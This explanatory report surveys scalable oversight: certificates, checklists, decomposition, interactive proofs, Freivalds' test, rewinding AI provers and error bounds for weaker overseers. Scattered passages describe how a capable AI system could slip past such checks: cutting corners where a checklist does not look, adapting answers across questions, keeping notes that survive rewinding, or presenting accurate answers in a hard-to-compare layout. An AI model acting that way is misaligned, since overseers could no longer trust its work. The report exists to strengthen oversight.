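# Making oversight tasks simple enough for weaker overseers to carry out reliably

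## What is a simple oversight task?

A simple oversight task is a small, fixed check that lets a person or an AI model judge the work of a more capable AI system without redoing it. Examples include ticking items on a list, comparing two entries in a table, approving or refusing a single action, and reading the statement of a theorem while software verifies the proof. Such tasks matter because AI systems now produce a great deal of work that the people responsible for it cannot examine in full, because it is too hard for them or there is too much of it.

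An overseer decides whether to accept an AI system's output or action, and may be a person or another AI model. A weaker overseer could not have produced the work, or has less information about it than the system that did. A check is one prescribed pass-or-fail test of an output or action. A whole review, which may contain many checks, can end in false acceptance, where the overseer accepts bad work, or false rejection, where the overseer rejects good work. Both errors matter, because an overseer who rejects everything avoids false acceptance but is useless.

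Suppose a company asks an AI system to add partial refunds to the program that takes its card payments. The system submits a change of 2,000 lines. The overseer is a competent programmer who has never worked on the payment code and has one afternoon to review the change. Google's *Small CLs*, a public guide for programmers (a CL is one proposed change), says that 100 lines is usually reasonable, that 1,000 lines, half the size of the refund change, is usually too large, and that reviewers may refuse a change for its size alone.

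### Why overseers are often weaker than what they check

Scalable oversight methods are meant to let weaker overseers judge the work of stronger AI systems. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) described the problem as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. In their small-scale version of this problem, participants answered specialist exam questions, or questions about a long story they had too little time to read, and could consult a chat assistant that often made mistakes. With its help, they scored about 10 percentage points higher than the assistant did alone and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided, though they still got many questions wrong.

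An overseer can also be weak because there is too much to check. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, cite a 2016 definition of scalable oversight that concerned making good use of limited human attention. They argue that the volume of AI output threatens to overwhelm human oversight long before the output exceeds what experts can understand. The payment overseer is weak in this sense, because they could probably follow every line if they had two weeks.

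Software companies already have this problem. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's AI model, Claude, wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged as of May 2026, and its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590. Of those who compared the present with the time before AI-assisted coding, 60% said they saw oversized changes more often and 13% said less often. About a third said that, at least half the time, they reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted to. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) found that most AI-generated changes on the public code-hosting site GitHub receive no review.

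### Five ways to shrink the job

The overseer can demand evidence that is quick to check. The AI system might run its new code against a practice copy of the bank's system and provide a table with one row per refund, showing the original charge, the amount returned and the amount left. The overseer then picks some rows and compares them with the practice bank's own records, which the AI system cannot edit. Computer scientists call such extra evidence a certificate. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) gives an everyday example. A conference organiser could not easily rebuild an AI-written schedule, but can ask whether a speaker named Lee is able to attend both of Lee's sessions. If one runs from 10:00 to 10:30 and the other from 10:15 to 10:45, those two entries are enough to show that Lee cannot.

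Or the overseer can split the judgement into smaller ones, which is called decomposition. Google's guide recommends tidying old code separately from adding new features, and dividing a large change by file, by layer of the system or by feature. The refund change might become fifteen pieces, each small enough to read. Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI*, trace the idea to the phased inspections of the early 1990s, in which each pass over a program looked for only one property. Even if every piece is sound, someone still has to judge whether the whole change is.

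A written list, usually called a rubric in AI work, fixes the criteria beforehand, often as yes/no questions. For the payment program, the questions might be whether every refund creates an entry in the accounts and whether the code refuses a refund larger than the charge. Formal code inspections used written checklists from the 1970s on, and no program could pass until someone had verified its corrections against them. The overseer doesn't have to think of the right questions under time pressure because the list's writer has already done so, though perhaps not well.

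The fourth way is to have the overseer approve or refuse a request instead of marking the code. The request might be to install a change on the live system or refund a customer 40 euros. A person can answer in seconds, but that speed is also the problem. One developer whom Newman and colleagues interviewed said of hurried colleagues that "they want an approval, they don't want a review".

Finally, the overseer can hand the check to software. Programmers have done this for years with automated tests that run whenever someone proposes a change. Kamalı and colleagues cite a study in which over 90% of the GitHub projects examined had set up such a system. In more demanding cases, software can check a mathematical proof that a program meets a specification, which is a precise statement of what the program should do. A person then has to make sure the specification describes what the company wants.

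Real reviews combine these. The payment team might run automated tests, give the overseer a six-item checklist for whatever the tests don't cover, and finish with an approve button.

### Three meanings of "without error"

One check on that list is that no customer gets back more than they paid. The overseer's task is to compare 20 rows of the refund table with the bank's records. Saying the overseer did this without error could mean any of three things.

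It could mean that the overseer carried out the check correctly. If a row shows 410 euros returned on a charge of 401 and the overseer takes the two numbers for the same, that is an execution error. The evidence was on the screen and the fault got through anyway. (Execution errors can also run the other way, and sink a good change because somebody misread a correct row.)

Carrying out a check reliably could mean catching what the check was meant to catch. Suppose new code sends a refund a second time whenever the bank's reply arrives late, but the bank replied promptly in all 20 sampled cases. The overseer reads all 20 correctly, and the code passes the check. This is a false pass, in which the overseer follows the procedure exactly but still approves bad work.

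Or it could mean that the checks together covered everything that matters. The new code might also write customers' full card numbers into a log file that half the company can open. Checking refund totals more carefully won't reveal this, because no item on the list mentions log files, which is a coverage gap.

Fixing one of these problems does little for the others. If a program compares the rows instead of a person, nobody misreads them, but the program will still miss the late-reply fault every time. If the team adds late replies to the test, it catches the double refund, but the card numbers are still in the log. Adding an item about logs covers the card numbers but gives the overseer one more thing to get wrong. Zhang and colleagues show formally that each additional check guards against false claims but also gives a true claim another chance to fail.

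Their model treats the first two kinds of error separately. It sets an upper limit on how often a correctly executed check passes a false claim, and a lower limit on how often the human executes the check correctly. Coverage depends instead on the choice of example. "This schedule has no conflicts" breaks down into a complete list of requirements, which the organiser can write out before the AI system says anything: each session must fit the availability of its speakers and room, and no two sessions that share a speaker or room may overlap. "This change to the payment program is good" has no such list. A developer in the study by Newman and colleagues described an AI-written change that fixed the intended problem but would also have damaged the way nearly everyone viewed their mail. The team noticed only after accepting it. That sounds like a coverage gap, though the same thing would have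 happened if the team had checked mail display and the check had failed to reveal the damage.

### Training signals and deployment decisions

Developers use checks for two purposes. During training, a model makes many attempts at a task, a check scores each one, and the training procedure adjusts the model towards whatever scored well. In deployment, an overseer uses the check to decide whether to accept an output or allow an action.

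Training can still work when many of the verdicts are wrong. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained a small language model on basic programming problems and corrupted the scores. For each group of attempts at a problem, there was a fixed chance that they would invert every test result, turning passes into failures and vice versa. With a 20% chance of inversion, the trained model's average score stayed within one percentage point of the score after clean training, although a loss of nearly three points is within the statistical uncertainty. With a 40% chance, performance dropped substantially.

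Training depends on the difference, A, between each attempt's score and the scores of the others in its group. Inverting the whole group's scores turns A into −A. If this happens with probability p, the average signal is (1 − p)A − pA = (1 − 2p)A. At p = 0.2 this is 0.6A, which is weaker than A but has the same direction, and direction is what matters over many rounds.

How well training tolerates noise also depends on the kind of errors. When Plesner and colleagues corrupted individual test results separately, at a rate of only 10%, the same model's best score fell from 0.900 to 0.854. All of this noise was random. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, surveyed 58 studies and concluded that random errors mostly slow learning, while false passes that a model can learn to trigger may stall or wreck training.

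Being right on average is not enough when a single deployment decision can do serious harm. If the overseer installs the refund change on Friday and it pays thousands of customers twice over the weekend, the month's correct verdicts don't undo the damage. Paul Christiano's essay *Low stakes alignment* gives the condition under which average performance is enough: people must care very little about any small number of decisions, and only about behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to gather new data and retrain the system. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) relies on the same condition. It argues that a system which answers correctly most of the time is safe enough, provided the remaining errors cannot cause unacceptable outcomes. Some deployed work meets this condition, such as correcting spelling on a help page, but moving other people's money mostly doesn't.

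Training and everyday use call for different balances between missed errors and false alarms. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) built an automated code reviewer at OpenAI. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, they report that an over-sensitive check is acceptable in training, where the aim is to catch as many errors as possible. For the version engineers use, they accepted somewhat more missed errors in exchange for fewer false alarms, because people stop using a reviewer that keeps raising false alarms.

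### The case for simplification, and the worry

Defenders of simple checks can argue that nobody is going to read the 2,000 lines with full attention, so the realistic alternative is a tired skim followed by approval. Even ordinary human review often misses bugs, and Kamalı and colleagues cite a study of the Mozilla project in which 54% of reviews missed bugs in the approved changes. A short list that an overseer completes may well work better than a skim.

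The stronger argument is that a good check need not get harder as the AI system gets better. Comparing Lee's two sessions takes the same effort whether a secretary or a superhuman planner drew up the schedule. Zhang and colleagues prove that if both kinds of error are limited in each check, a review can keep the chance of accepting a false claim below a chosen level, whatever strategy the AI system uses. They also identify conditions under which a series of small checks meets its error targets, while a single pass over everything with the same total effort is too demanding to carry out reliably. Trębacz and colleagues observe that writing a correct code change often takes a broad search, whereas showing that a change is wrong usually takes a few well-aimed tests. Their reviewer found a large share of known serious bugs using a small fraction of the computation needed to write the code, though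 with less computation its performance fell off faster on AI-written code than on human-written code.

The overseer may end up certifying something they do not understand. Bodkin and colleagues write that "approval of AI-written output without comprehension is meaningless". A person who understands the payment program might notice the card numbers in the log while looking for something else, but a person working down a list has no reason to open that file. Worse, the AI system may know the program better than whoever wrote the list, and if it has any tendency to cut corners, it can do so in places the list doesn't cover and still pass every check. Trębacz and colleagues have reason to trust their own reviewer, yet they call over-reliance a serious risk because teams could come to treat a clean review as a guarantee. Anthropic reports that, in a retrospective test, automated review of every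 change would have caught only roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai service.

Christiano describes a slower version, in which no single decision matters much but things still get worse "in a thousand tiny pieces", none of which people can understand. Small checks on each piece might not help, since each piece might pass.

Bodkin and colleagues would raise the overseer's understanding to the level the work requires, rather than simplify the work. Under their proposal, the people responsible for a piece of AI research or engineering must explain it to independent auditors without AI assistance, and development stops if they can't. At the payment company, somebody would have to be able to explain what the new code does when the bank's reply is late. A defender of simple checks would answer that the company wanted a list because it had nobody who could do that on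 the afternoon in question.

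## Why can checking an answer be easier than finding it?

To find out whether 8,051 is prime, a person can divide it by 2, 3, 5, 7 and each following prime, but none divides it evenly until the 23rd, which is 83. A person who already has the numbers 83 and 97 only needs to multiply them. The product is 8,051, so 8,051 is composite (it has factors other than 1 and itself), even if the two numbers came from an untrustworthy source. They are a certificate, and a better one than the refund table in the payment example, because nobody could produce such evidence for a false claim.

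Nobody has proved that answers like this are hard to find. P is the class of yes/no questions that a computer can answer quickly, meaning in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. NP is the class of yes/no questions for which every "yes" answer has a certificate that a computer can check that quickly. Whether P and NP are the same class is an open problem, but the methods below don't depend on its solution. They limit how often a wrong answer passes a check, and the limit is the same however hard the right answer was to find.

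### Answers that come with evidence

Some questions need one kind of certificate for "yes" and another for "no". Suppose an organiser must put 400 guests in two rooms so that no two guests who have quarrelled share a room. Mathematicians would draw this as a graph, with a dot for each guest and a line for each quarrel, and ask whether the graph is bipartite, meaning that two colours are enough to give the ends of every line different colours. If the answer is yes, the room list (a two-colouring) is the certificate. For each quarrel, the organiser checks that the list puts the two guests in different rooms.

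If the guests can't be split between two rooms so that no one shares a room with someone they have quarrelled with, a ring of quarrels with an odd number of people in it proves this. Say Ana has quarrelled with Ben, Ben with Cleo, Cleo with Dev, Dev with Eve, and Eve with Ana. If Ana goes in the first room, Ben must go in the second, Cleo in the first, Dev in the second and Eve in the first, which puts Eve in the same room as Ana. A checker can confirm this without considering the other 395 guests.

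In *Certifying Algorithms*, McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues (2010) use two-colouring to introduce certifying algorithms, which are programs that return evidence with every answer. They stress how little the user has to understand. Proving that every impossible seating problem contains an odd ring takes some work, but the organiser doesn't need that proof and only has to see why an odd ring makes the seating impossible.

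A certificate can even show that no better answer exists. For example, the equation 77 = 2 × 1,001 − 5 × 385 shows that no number larger than 77 divides both 1,001 and 385. Any number that divides both must divide the right-hand side, so it divides 77 and can't be larger. To confirm that 77 is the largest common divisor, the user only has to check the equation and check that 77 divides both numbers.

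Mehlhorn and his co-author Näher came to this approach through a bug. In 1991 their software library, LEDA, gained a program that tested whether a graph is planar, meaning it can be drawn without any lines crossing. Two years later a researcher sent them a planar drawing of a graph that the program had classified as non-planar. After taking some days to find the mistake, they adopted the rule that a program should prove its answers in a form its user can easily check. The checkers turned out to be much shorter than the programs. LEDA's planarity module has 900 lines and its checkers have 130. For maximum matching, which pairs up as many of a graph's dots as possible along its lines, the figures are 280 and 26.

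Short programs can still be wrong. While trying to prove LEDA's matching checker correct, Alkassar, Böhme and colleagues found that it never tested whether the proposed pairs were lines of the graph (*A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations*, 2013). The checker was one page long, and its developers had considered it too simple to get wrong. *Trustworthy Graph Algorithms* (2019) points out that an error goes unnoticed only if a program returns a wrong output and the checker then misses it. This is a fair defence against accidental bugs, which are unlikely to produce exactly the wrong outputs that the checker misses, but a weaker one against a prover that searches for those outputs.

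The evidence is necessary here. McConnell and colleagues argue that if someone could check a bare "yes" or "no" much faster than solving the problem, they could solve it just as fast by checking both answers and seeing which one passed.

### A random test for a long answer

A longer answer can sometimes serve as its own evidence. *Designing Programs that Check Their Work* (Blum and Kannan, 1995) studies checkers that mostly work without such a certificate. The checker can also run the program under test on inputs other than the one in question. It must accept with high probability if the program is right on every input, and reject with high probability if the program's answer on the input in question is wrong.

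The words "very probably" are needed because these checkers make random choices. Randomness helps because a fixed test misses the same errors every time, and a cheat who knows the test can exploit that. Casting out nines, an old way of checking multiplication, is a fixed test. The pupil adds up the digits of each number until one digit remains, then checks that the digits for the two factors multiply to a number that reduces to the digit for the answer. For 12 × 13 = 156, the factors reduce to 3 and 4, whose product, 12, reduces to 3, and 156 also reduces to 3. But 165 reduces to 3 as well, so the test never catches a pupil who swaps two digits of the answer, and a cheat can pass with any wrong answer that reduces to 3.

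Rūsiņš Freivalds published a randomized method for checking matrix products in 1977. A matrix is a grid of numbers, and each entry of the product AB comes from multiplying a row of A by a column of B, entry by entry, and adding the results. If A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has the rows (2, 0) and (1, 5), then AB has the rows (4, 10) and (10, 20). Suppose a prover claims that the product is a matrix C with the rows (4, 10) and (10, 21), whose last entry is wrong.

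The verifier tosses a coin for each column to get a list r of 0s and 1s. It multiplies B by r, multiplies A by the result, and compares this with C times r. If C were correct, the two sides would agree for every r. With the wrong C, the four possible lists give:

| r | A(Br) | Cr | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (14, 30) | (14, 31) | error caught |
| (0, 1) | (10, 20) | (10, 21) | error caught |
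| (1, 0) | (4, 10) | (4, 10) | error slips through |
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | error slips through |

Any wrong product passes this test with probability at most 1/2. To see why, let D be the true product minus the claimed one. If the claim is wrong, D has at least one nonzero entry d, say in row i and column j. The two sides of the test differ by Dr, and entry i of Dr equals d·rⱼ + s, where s depends only on the other coin tosses. So the entry is s if rⱼ = 0 and s + d if rⱼ = 1. These two numbers differ by d, so they can't both be zero, and at least one of the two equally likely results of that toss exposes the error. With fresh tosses each time, a wrong product passes k tests with probability at most (1/2)ᵏ, which is below one in a million for k = 20, while a correct product always passes.

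Checking saves more work as the matrices get larger. Multiplying two matrices of 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns by the schoolbook method takes a billion multiplications. One test of the answer takes at most three million, so 20 tests take at most 60 million.

All of this assumes that the prover hands over C before the verifier tosses the coins. A prover who knew that r would be (1, 0) could fill the second column of C with wrong numbers without being caught. Everything that follows depends on some form of the same requirement.

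### Asking the prover questions

In the 1980s Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff defined interactive proofs, in which the verifier questions the prover instead of reading a finished certificate. In a standard illustration, a woman who can't tell red from green holds two balls that look the same to her, and a friend claims that they have different colours. She puts them behind her back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks the friend whether she swapped them. If the colours differ, the friend can always tell. If they don't, the friend can only guess, and will be right half the time. Correct answers in 20 rounds out of 20 are therefore very good evidence that the colours differ, even though she can't see the difference herself, because the chance of guessing correctly every time is less than one in a million.

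An interactive proof must be complete, meaning that an honest prover can convince the verifier of a true claim. It must also be sound, meaning that no prover can convince the verifier of a false claim except with a small probability. In this report, a failure of completeness is a false rejection and a failure of soundness is a false acceptance.

Adi Shamir's 1992 theorem, IP = PSPACE, shows how much a fast verifier can settle by questioning one all-powerful prover. IP is the class of yes/no questions that can be settled this way, and PSPACE is the class that a computer can settle with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. One question in PSPACE is whether the first player can force a win in a board game with a limited number of moves. A written winning strategy would need a reply to every line of play and could be astronomically long, but the prover needs only a fairly short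 conversation to convince the verifier that one exists.

The method turns a yes/no claim into arithmetic. Suppose the prover claims that the values of f(x, y) = 3xy + x + 2 add up to 15 over the four cases in which x and y are each 0 or 1. (The real total is 13.) The verifier asks for a formula for the subtotal f(x, 0) + f(x, 1). The correct formula is 5x + 4, which gives 4 for x = 0 and 9 for x = 1, and these add up to 13. To defend 15, the prover has to send a different formula, such as 5x + 5. The verifier then picks a random number from a large range, say x = 7, and works out f(7, 0) + f(7, 1) = 9 + 30 = 39. The prover's formula gives 40, so the verifier knows it is wrong. Almost any choice of x would have exposed the error, because two different straight lines meet in at most one point.

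With 50 variables the sum has more than a quadrillion terms, so the verifier can't compute the subtotal itself. Instead it asks for a formula for the next variable and picks another random number, and after 50 rounds it has to compute only one value of f. But the inputs to f may now be numbers like 7, although x originally stood for yes or no. This will cause problems when f involves human judgement.

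### Reading a few places in a long proof

Checking random places in an ordinary document is a poor way to find a rare mistake. If one line in a 10,000-line proof is wrong, a person who reads 20 random lines has a 0.2% chance of seeing it. The conference schedule has the same problem. Zhang and colleagues calculate that checking one of its J requirements at random exposes a conflict with probability at least 1/J, which is small if J is large.

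A probabilistically checkable proof is written so that a verifier can check it without reading all of it. In work published in 1998, Sanjeev Arora, Shmuel Safra and others showed that every claim with an ordinary certificate also has one in a special encoding. The verifier only has to read a fixed number of randomly chosen places, however long the proof is. The encoding uses error-correcting codes, which turn any two different messages into strings that differ in many positions. As a result, a proof of a false claim can't look right nearly everywhere.

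If a matrix with 1,000 rows and columns has one wrong entry, someone who samples an entry at random has a one-in-a-million chance of finding it. Freivalds' check instead multiplies the matrix by a random list of 0s and 1s, which combines entries so that at least half of all possible lists expose the error.

The prover must write the whole encoded proof before learning which places the verifier will read. To write it, the prover needs a complete record of a precisely defined computation.

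### Restarting an AI prover

An AI model that answers questions one at a time hasn't written anything down, so it could adapt each answer to the questions it has already heard. One classical remedy is to question two provers that can't talk to each other. Another is to make the prover commit to its proof with cryptography.

*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) uses the fact that an AI model can run on the verifier's own machine. The verifier saves the model's state, asks a question, then restores the saved state before asking the next one. The model answers each question without any memory of the others, so its answers are as fixed as if it had written them all down in advance. This guarantee fails if the model can store notes somewhere that restoring the saved state doesn't erase, as an agent with a shared folder or web access could.

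One protocol covers computations that consult an oracle, which is a black box such as a human expert or a database. The prover supplies an answer for every consultation and proves that the final output follows from those answers. The verifier then checks a few randomly chosen answers against the real oracle. This works only if the computation is robust, meaning that the output stays the same when up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers are wrong. To defend a false output, the prover must therefore falsify more than that fraction of the answers, so t random checks miss all the false ones with probability at most (1 − ε)ᵗ. If ε is 10%, 18 checks reduce this probability to about 15%, and repeating the protocol makes it as small as the verifier likes.

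In Guan and colleagues' test, the oracle was an image classifier that guessed a handwritten digit from six pixels, and the computation took a majority vote over as many as 67 million such guesses. The verifier consulted the classifier only about 76 times per run, and at the largest size it took 12% of the time needed to compute the vote directly. The prover took about 60 times as long as the direct computation. The researchers acknowledge that this task doesn't require a prover, since the verifier could estimate the majority by sampling a similar number of guesses itself.

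They also compared rewinding with Flock, a fast existing proof system that relies on cryptography, on an ordinary computation without an oracle. Their prover was 1.8 to 2.1 times faster, partly because it skips the cryptographic commitments and partly because it uses a lower security setting. They justify the lower setting on the grounds that their prover gets one attempt per run in front of the verifier, whereas a prover using Flock could retry in private until an attempt succeeded by chance.

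Avoiding cryptography also removes the need to rely on unproven assumptions that certain problems are hard. Guan and colleagues note that AI is bringing such assumptions under closer scrutiny. They cite October 2026 preprints from OpenAI and Anthropic that present AI-discovered refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long it must take to solve a standard logic problem. Their own protocol is sound even against a prover with unlimited computing power.

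### Which oversight tasks meet the conditions?

Quite a few technical tasks have answers that are easier to check than to find. *Gaussian Variant of Freivalds' Algorithm for Efficient and Reliable Matrix Product Verification* (Mascagni, Ji and Li, 2017) proposes a version of Freivalds' check for catching faults in large numerical calculations. Matching, routing and scheduling problems often have certificates, and McConnell and colleagues knew of more than a hundred certifying algorithms in 2010. Blockchains already use cryptographic proof systems of the same family as Flock, and proof assistants do something similar for mathematics. Software can do the checking in all these cases, which matters because people make mistakes and the classical theorems assume a verifier that doesn't.

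The claim must also be exact. If a checker for a sorting program tests only whether the output is in order, a program that returns "1, 2, 3" for every input will pass. Most people would call sorting a completely clear task, but this check still has a coverage gap. To close it, the checker must also compare the output with the original items, using its own copy in case the program has altered the input. Writing a checker can reveal such gaps, and Mehlhorn and Näher found hidden assumptions in several of LEDA's specifications this way.

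For the payment program, "no refund exceeds its charge" is exact enough to prove, but "the change is good" is too vague. The company could in principle also get a proof that a certain neural network produced the code, since running a network is a precisely defined computation, but that proof wouldn't show whether the code works.

*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) deals with tasks that depend on human judgement. The proof of IP = PSPACE doesn't work for these tasks, as the example with x = 7 shows. A lawyer can say whether a clause is fair, but has no answer for a clause whose number isn't on the list. A database can supply a value if someone first extends its entries into a polynomial, and Chen and colleagues have a protocol for that case. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2025) proved that no single-prover protocol can work for every task that depends on human judgement, essentially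 because an output may depend on every one of the oracle's answers, and the verifier then has to check them all.

Robustness is one way around this limit. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) lists only one other in use so far, which is to assume an honest opponent in a debate, and proposes a third. Chen and colleagues think robustness is natural for human judgement, since people make mistakes anyway and a result that depends on a single answer isn't worth much. Where a task isn't robust, they suggest asking several people and taking the majority answer.

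That suggestion works well against occasional errors, but less well against a prover that puts all its lies in one place. The main example in *How to Avoid Debate* is a long contract in which every passage has to be right. Suppose it has 500 clauses, one of them bad, and five lawyers would judge each clause, giving 2,500 opinions. The prover can get the contract accepted by misreporting just three of the opinions on the bad clause. A verifier who picks 500 opinions at random and puts those questions to the lawyers again will miss all three lies about half the time, despite asking as many questions as the contract has clauses.

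The refund table has the same weakness. If the new code gets one refund in ten wrong, a sample of 20 rows has an 88% chance of including a bad one, but if it gets one in a thousand wrong, the chance is only 2%. The overseer could settle for checking that at least 95% of refunds are right, but a random sample is enough for that without any help from a prover, as with the vote on handwritten digits. The new protocols are useful for tasks in between, where no single judgement decides the result but the computation does more than count the judgements, for instance by using earlier answers to choose later questions.

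## How reliable must each small check be?

Suppose the payment overseer compares 100 refunds with the bank's records instead of 20, and has a 1% chance of misjudging each one. If the errors are independent, meaning that a mistake on one row doesn't change the chance of a mistake on another, the chance of getting all 100 right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. To raise that chance to 95%, the overseer could misjudge only about one row in 2,000.

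An overseer can misjudge a row and still reach the right verdict. If exactly one refund is wrong, the overseer accepts the bad change only by misjudging that row, which has at most a 1% chance of happening. Mistakes on correct rows mainly cause good changes to be rejected. If one failed row is enough to reject a change, and the overseer's mistakes are all mismatches that aren't there, a flawless change with 100 rows has only a 37% chance of being accepted.

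The overseer can reject fewer correct changes by rereading each row that fails and rejecting it only if it fails again. If the two readings err independently, the chance of failing a correct row drops from 1% to 0.01%, and a flawless change passes 99% of the time. But the overseer now has two chances to miss a bad row, and so misses it about 2% of the time.

Assuming that errors are independent is pessimistic for a long list. An overseer who reads every row correctly on 99 afternoons out of 100 and misreads every row on the other one also has a 1% error rate per row, yet gets the whole list right 99% of the time. An overseer who doesn't know how the errors are related can add up the error rates, because the chance of at least one error in n checks is never more than n times the error rate. For 100 rows and a 95% target, this again allows an error rate of one in 2,000.

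AI models can repeat a step far more often than a person would. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), a model answers each step repeatedly until one answer leads by a set margin of votes. If the model is right 99% of the time and only one wrong answer is possible, each vote added to the margin divides the odds of error by 99. A margin of two gives an error on about one step in 9,800, and a margin of four on about one in 96 million. A task with a hundred times as many steps therefore needs a margin only about one vote larger. Voting corrects errors that vary between attempts, but if the model misunderstands a step in the same way every time, the wrong answer wins.

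### Allowing for the overseer's mistakes

*Trust but Verify* (2026) summarises an earlier version of Zhang and colleagues' theory that left out human error. In that version, a false claim that passes one check with probability at most q passes five with probability at most q⁵. If q is 1/2, as in Freivalds' test, the bound is about 3.1%.

Zhang and colleagues also assume that the overseer carries out each check correctly with probability at least c, and that an honest AI system gives an adequate answer, such as the right record, with probability at least a. A check catches a false claim if the overseer does it correctly and it exposes the fault. Both happen with probability at least c(1 − q), so the false claim passes with probability at most 1 − c(1 − q). This bound assumes the worst case, in which a false claim always passes when the overseer does the check incorrectly.

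A true claim passes a check if the answer is adequate and the overseer makes no mistake, so its chance of passing is at least a × c. Multiplying the limits for every check in a review gives an upper limit on the chance of accepting a false claim and a lower limit on the chance of accepting a true one.

With q = 1/2, c = 0.9 and a = 1, the upper bound on the chance of false acceptance after five checks is 0.55⁵, or 5.0%, which isn't much worse than the 3.1% for a perfect overseer. But the guaranteed chance of accepting a true claim is only 0.9⁵, or 59%.

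Every factor in both products is below one, so each added check lowers both products. The soundness target sets a minimum length for the review, and the completeness target sets a maximum. Zhang and colleagues call the lengths that satisfy both the effective region. In their example, q is 0.2 and a is 1. The overseer has a 98.5% chance of getting the first check right, and that chance falls by 0.1 percentage points with each further check, as it might if the overseer were tiring. The targets are to accept at most 10% of false claims and at least 80% of true ones.

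| Checks | False claim accepted, at most | True claim accepted, at least | Both targets met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.2% | 98.5% | no |
| 2 | 4.5% | 96.9% | yes |
| 5 | 0.04% | 91.8% | yes |
| 11 | less than 0.00001% | 80.1% | yes |
| 12 | less than 0.00001% | 78.0% | no |

The bounds guarantee that a review of 2 to 11 checks meets both targets. A review of 12 checks might still meet them in practice, but the bounds don't guarantee it.

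Reliable checks matter more for accepting true claims than for rejecting false ones. In a five-check review with q = 0.2, an overseer who botched half the checks would still accept a false claim at most 7.8% of the time, because 0.6⁵ = 0.078. But to accept at least 90% of true claims, assuming the AI system always answers adequately, the overseer can botch no more than 2.1% of the checks in a review of five, 0.5% in one of 20 and 0.1% in one of 100.

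The overseer doesn't have to fix the number of checks beforehand. Zhang and colleagues also describe a version that keeps a running score, starting at 1. After each passed check, the overseer divides the score by the highest probability that a false claim would pass that check. If a check fails, the overseer rejects the claim. With a 10% limit on false acceptance, the overseer accepts when the score reaches 10. In the example above, the score rises to 4.7 after one pass and 22 after two, so the overseer accepts after the second check.

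The score works like a gambler's money in a game that is at best fair. If the claim is false, the average score never rises above its starting value of 1. The chance of ever reaching 10 is therefore at most 10%, because a higher chance would push the average above 1. This bound is the core of the soundness theorem.

The theorem allows the checks to be dependent, but the bound c must hold at every point in the review, whatever the AI system has just shown the overseer. This is a demanding requirement, because an AI system could give accurate answers in a layout that makes the comparison hard to do correctly. Zhang and colleagues warn that a success rate averaged over participants or tasks is not evidence for such a bound. Nobody has yet tested whether people can reliably carry out the checks the paper proposes.

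### When one check reveals very little

The conference schedule shows what happens when q is close to 1. Zhang and colleagues count 100 requirements for a schedule of ten sessions, one for each session and two for each of the 45 pairs of sessions. If the schedule has a conflict, an organiser who checks one requirement at random might have only a 1 in 100 chance of finding it.

Suppose the organiser carries out 90% of the checks correctly and wants to accept a bad schedule no more than 5% of the time. Each random check then catches a conflict with probability at least 0.9%, so a bad schedule passes any one check with probability at most 99.1%. To guarantee the 5% limit, the organiser needs 332 checks (the smallest n for which 0.991ⁿ is below 0.05), more than three times the length of the list.

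For a 5% target and a list of J requirements, the number of checks is roughly 3J/c, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. A conference with 50 sessions has 2,500 requirements and would take about 8,300 random checks. The organiser can follow up suspicious entries, but those questions provide no guaranteed evidence. If only one question in five is drawn at random, the ten-session schedule needs 1,663 rounds.

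At 90% accuracy per check, a good schedule's guaranteed chance of passing 332 checks in a row is less than one in a quadrillion. To accept 80% of good schedules, the organiser could get only about one check in 1,340 wrong. At that accuracy, 299 checks would be enough instead of 332.

Going through the whole list once is better. A conflict then goes unnoticed only if the organiser misjudges the requirement it breaks, so at 99% accuracy the chance of missing it is at most 1%. But the organiser would still reject most good schedules, because only 37% would pass all 100 checks at 99% accuracy, the same figure as at the start of this section. At 99.9% accuracy, 90% of good schedules would pass.

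Random checks are more useful when a fault shows up in many places. If a bad schedule always broke at least ten of the 100 requirements, 32 random checks would meet the 5% target. In the refund table, if 20 randomly chosen rows are all correct, the overseer can be 95% confident that no more than about 14% of refunds are wrong, provided the overseer reads every row correctly.

### Five small checks or one large one

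Zhang and colleagues also give an example in which small checks do better. An AI system has multiplied two 20-by-20 matrices. The overseer can multiply them again and compare the results, or run Freivalds' random test five times. Both designs have the same total effort budget. The overseer aims to accept at most 5% of wrong products and at least 90% of correct ones.

| Design | Wrong product accepted, at most | Correct product accepted, at least | Both targets met? |
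|---|---|---|---|
| One direct multiplication | 0.062 | 0.938 | no |
| Five small checks | 0.033 | 0.911 | yes |
| One direct multiplication, with half the assumed load | 0.034 | 0.966 | yes |

Direct multiplication is an exact test, so the overseer accepts a wrong product only by making a mistake, which happens 6.2% of the time in the example. Each small check is much weaker, but the overseer carries it out correctly about 99% of the time, and a wrong product is unlikely to pass five in a row.

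These percentages depend on an assumed cognitive load, a number for how much a person has to read and keep in mind. Zhang and colleagues set it at 0.20 for the direct multiplication and at between 0.010 and 0.014 for each small check. They describe these values as illustrative and did not measure them. The last row of the table shows that the advantage disappears if the load of the direct multiplication is 0.10 instead.

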